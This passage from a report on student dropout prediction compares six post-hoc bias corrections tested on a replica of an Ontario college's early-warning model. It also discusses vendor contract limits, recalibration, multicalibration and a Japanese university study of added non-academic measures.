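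*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes three dropout models in which neither copying records from small groups nor training a separate model for each group reduced bias. Both corrections may have made it worse for some students. The survey doesn't break these results down by parental education either, so no large test shows how well the corrections work for poorer pupils.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

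A college that buys its software usually can't retrain the model. McConvey and colleagues tested six corrections that don't require retraining, using their replica of the Ontario college's early warning model. They used half of the 168,550 records to train the replica, a quarter to calibrate it and set up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 to test both. They treated the replica as a vendor's sealed product during the tests, so the corrections could use its scores and each student's group and past results. One also used the college's other data to train a substitute model.

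The table compares domestic and international students.

| Correction | How it works | Domestic: misses / false alarms | International: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% / 8% | 56% / 2% |
| GetFair | Finds one threshold for everyone that balances fairness and accuracy | 50% / 5% | 56% / 2% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Converts the scores separately for each group | 44% / 8% | 56% / 2% |
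| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions according to group | 38% / 12% | 58% / 2% |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses the predictions that add most to the gap | 44% / 8% | 55% / 2% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on the student's group | 44% / 8% | 77% / 1% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets separate thresholds to flag about half of each group | 16% / 37% | 9% / 50% |

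Decoupled classifiers, which use a separate model for each group, changed no predictions when students were grouped by residency or gender, and only 23 when they were grouped by age. GetFair flagged fewer domestic students, which reduced false alarms but missed more students who should have been flagged.

Group-balanced conformal prediction found most of the struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of everyone at the college. McConvey and colleagues calculate that 15 advisers with 3,000 new students would each have to contact about 100 in the first weeks of term. That workload depends on the 50% target the researchers chose. The uncorrected model flagged about 18% of students, and a target near that rate would have made flag rates similar across groups without adding to the advisers' work.

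#### Two corrections in the wrong direction

The reject option and bias mitigation both require a disadvantaged group to be identified. These versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods widened that difference.

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students the system missed from 56% to 77%. Advisers would have had no reason to call the students it missed. The paper describes the changes as favouring the group that was already ahead, but they did not favour the struggling students in that group.

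The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option narrowed the difference from 16.1 points to 8.6, but misses among domestic students rose from 44% to 50%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions. A college could have avoided the first mistake by checking which group the method would help.

#### An improvement only on the dashboard

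Modification with bias scores changed 4,842 predictions. This cut false alarms from 3% to below 1% among women and from 7% to below 1% among men, almost closing the gap between them. However, misses rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men, and accuracy fell from about 84% to 79%.

McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the chosen measure improves while students' chances of getting help stay the same or get worse. A college that measured only the gap in false alarms would have judged the correction a success.

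None of the six corrections clearly helped the 42 test students whose gender was unknown or recorded as neither male nor female. The college's records of family background were too incomplete to test how the corrections affected students of different socio-economic status.

The exact figures come from one college and a replica, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods. The risk of picking the wrong group probably applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on how the replica distributes its errors.

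### What a buyer can change

Colleges either buy a finished prediction service or use software that builds a model automatically from their own records. McConvey and colleagues report that contracts generally forbid changes to the training, the algorithm or its internal settings. Staff at the Ontario college could add new predictors but not adjust the algorithm the software had selected.

A college that buys a sealed model can't apply reweighting or fairness penalties, including the corrections that did best in the American tests. It may be able to withhold a predictor such as postcode, but it can't foresee how that will change the predictions. It is mostly limited to working with the output, by setting its own thresholds, converting the scores, or checking them against a simple list of absences and failed courses.

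Some published methods for correcting bias are impractical. McConvey and colleagues dropped one of seven methods, xOrder, because it handles only two groups at a time. They estimated that comparing domestic and international students alone would take months of computing and over 100 gigabytes of memory. They also suggest that contracts should give colleges the right to have the model retrained when a college's circumstances change.

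### Errors that a correction can remove

The Ontario results support the complaint that corrections only rearrange errors. That is mostly true when scores are calibrated and base rates differ, for the mathematical reasons given earlier, but it isn't true when the scores are wrong.

Suppose a district gives 60 places to better-off pupils whose predicted risk of not graduating is 30% but whose true risk is 10%, while 60 low-income pupils with a true risk of 20% get none. Correcting the predictions moves the places to the low-income pupils. The district then reaches 12 future non-graduates instead of 6, so misses and false alarms both fall by 6.

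Wisconsin's scores had a fault of this kind. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out that the fault carried over to the risk categories, where the average score differed from the actual graduation rate. The state could have replaced each score with the graduation rate of earlier pupils with the same score in the same group. White pupils who scored 35 and non-White pupils who scored 60 would then both have received a score of about 80. This needs only old scores and graduation records, so a buyer can do it without the vendor's formula. Converting scores by race could face the legal objection described earlier, but that objection doesn't apply to lunch status.

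After recalibrating a model, a school has to choose its threshold again, because the same number now represents a different level of risk. In Ontario, recalibrating without a new threshold raised the miss rate among students under 25 from 34% to 43%, since fewer students scored above the old threshold. The school also needs results from its own pupils. In *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026), every prediction model overestimated students' risk when researchers applied it at another university. A standard recalibration couldn't fully correct this, because the two universities' failure rates were too different.

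Some corrections narrow the gap in errors between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. *Predicting Early Dropout* reports narrowing the gap in the average risk score of students who stayed. This kind of correction works only if the groups' dropout rates are fairly close, because a group's dropout rate limits what this average can be when the scores are calibrated.

#### Calibration for overlapping groups

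Recalibrating by income and by disability separately can leave the scores wrong for pupils who are both poor and disabled. Suppose 400 pupils all have a risk score of 20%:

| | With a disability (not graduating) | Without a disability (not graduating) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 50 (15) | 150 (25) | 200 (40) |
| Others | 50 (5) | 150 (35) | 200 (40) |
| All | 100 (20) | 300 (60) | 400 (80) |

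Every total comes to 20%, so separate checks by income and by disability find nothing. But 30% of the low-income pupils with disabilities won't graduate on time. Multicalibration, which *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes as calibration tested over many subgroups at once, is meant to catch this. In a simple version, for every group on a list and every score *s*,

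|share of the group's pupils with score s who have the outcome − s| ≤ α

where α is the largest error the school will tolerate. One way to achieve it is to look for a group that breaks the rule, move its scores to the observed rate, and search again. With α at 5 points, the first step raises the 50 low-income pupils with disabilities to 30%. The other pupils with disabilities who still have a score of 20% now fail only 10% of the time, so the second step lowers them to 10%. The remaining groups are at 17% and 23%, within the limit, and the search stops.

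Multicalibration can't make up for small numbers of pupils. If 15 of 50 pupils in a group fail, the 95% interval for the group's failure rate runs from about 17% to 43%. The true rate could still be 20%, so the correction could be fitting random variation. Multicalibration also doesn't remove differences in false-alarm rates that arise because groups fail at different rates.

#### Adding better information

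New information about pupils can in principle reduce both misses and false alarms. Researchers tested this on 2,457 first-year students at a private university in Japan. They first used school records, background and tests taken on arrival to predict who would have a first-term grade average below 2.0. They then added 33 measures of non-academic skills, such as planning and coping with stress, from an assessment about three weeks into the term.

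The researchers called students "at-risk" if they had at least two of four characteristics: being male, enrolling in one department, entering through an athletic or cultural route, or coming from a low-ranking high school. The university had no data on family income or parents' education, so this is not a comparison by SES. Of the 315 at-risk students, 42% had low grades, compared with 16% of the rest.

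| | At-risk students' AUC | Other students' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| With the 33 measures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| With the 33 measures | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The extra measures improved the predictions slightly for both groups and left the gap between them about the same. A random forest ranked the at-risk students better than the other models did, but its scores were badly calibrated.

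More importantly for a support system, both models in the table underestimated the risk of the at-risk students they gave low scores, even with the new measures. A college that relied on the scores would probably not have contacted these students. The skills assessment may have been the wrong way to find them, because at-risk students did better on it, on average, than everyone else. Attendance and marks from the first weeks of term might have revealed more, but the university didn't have them.
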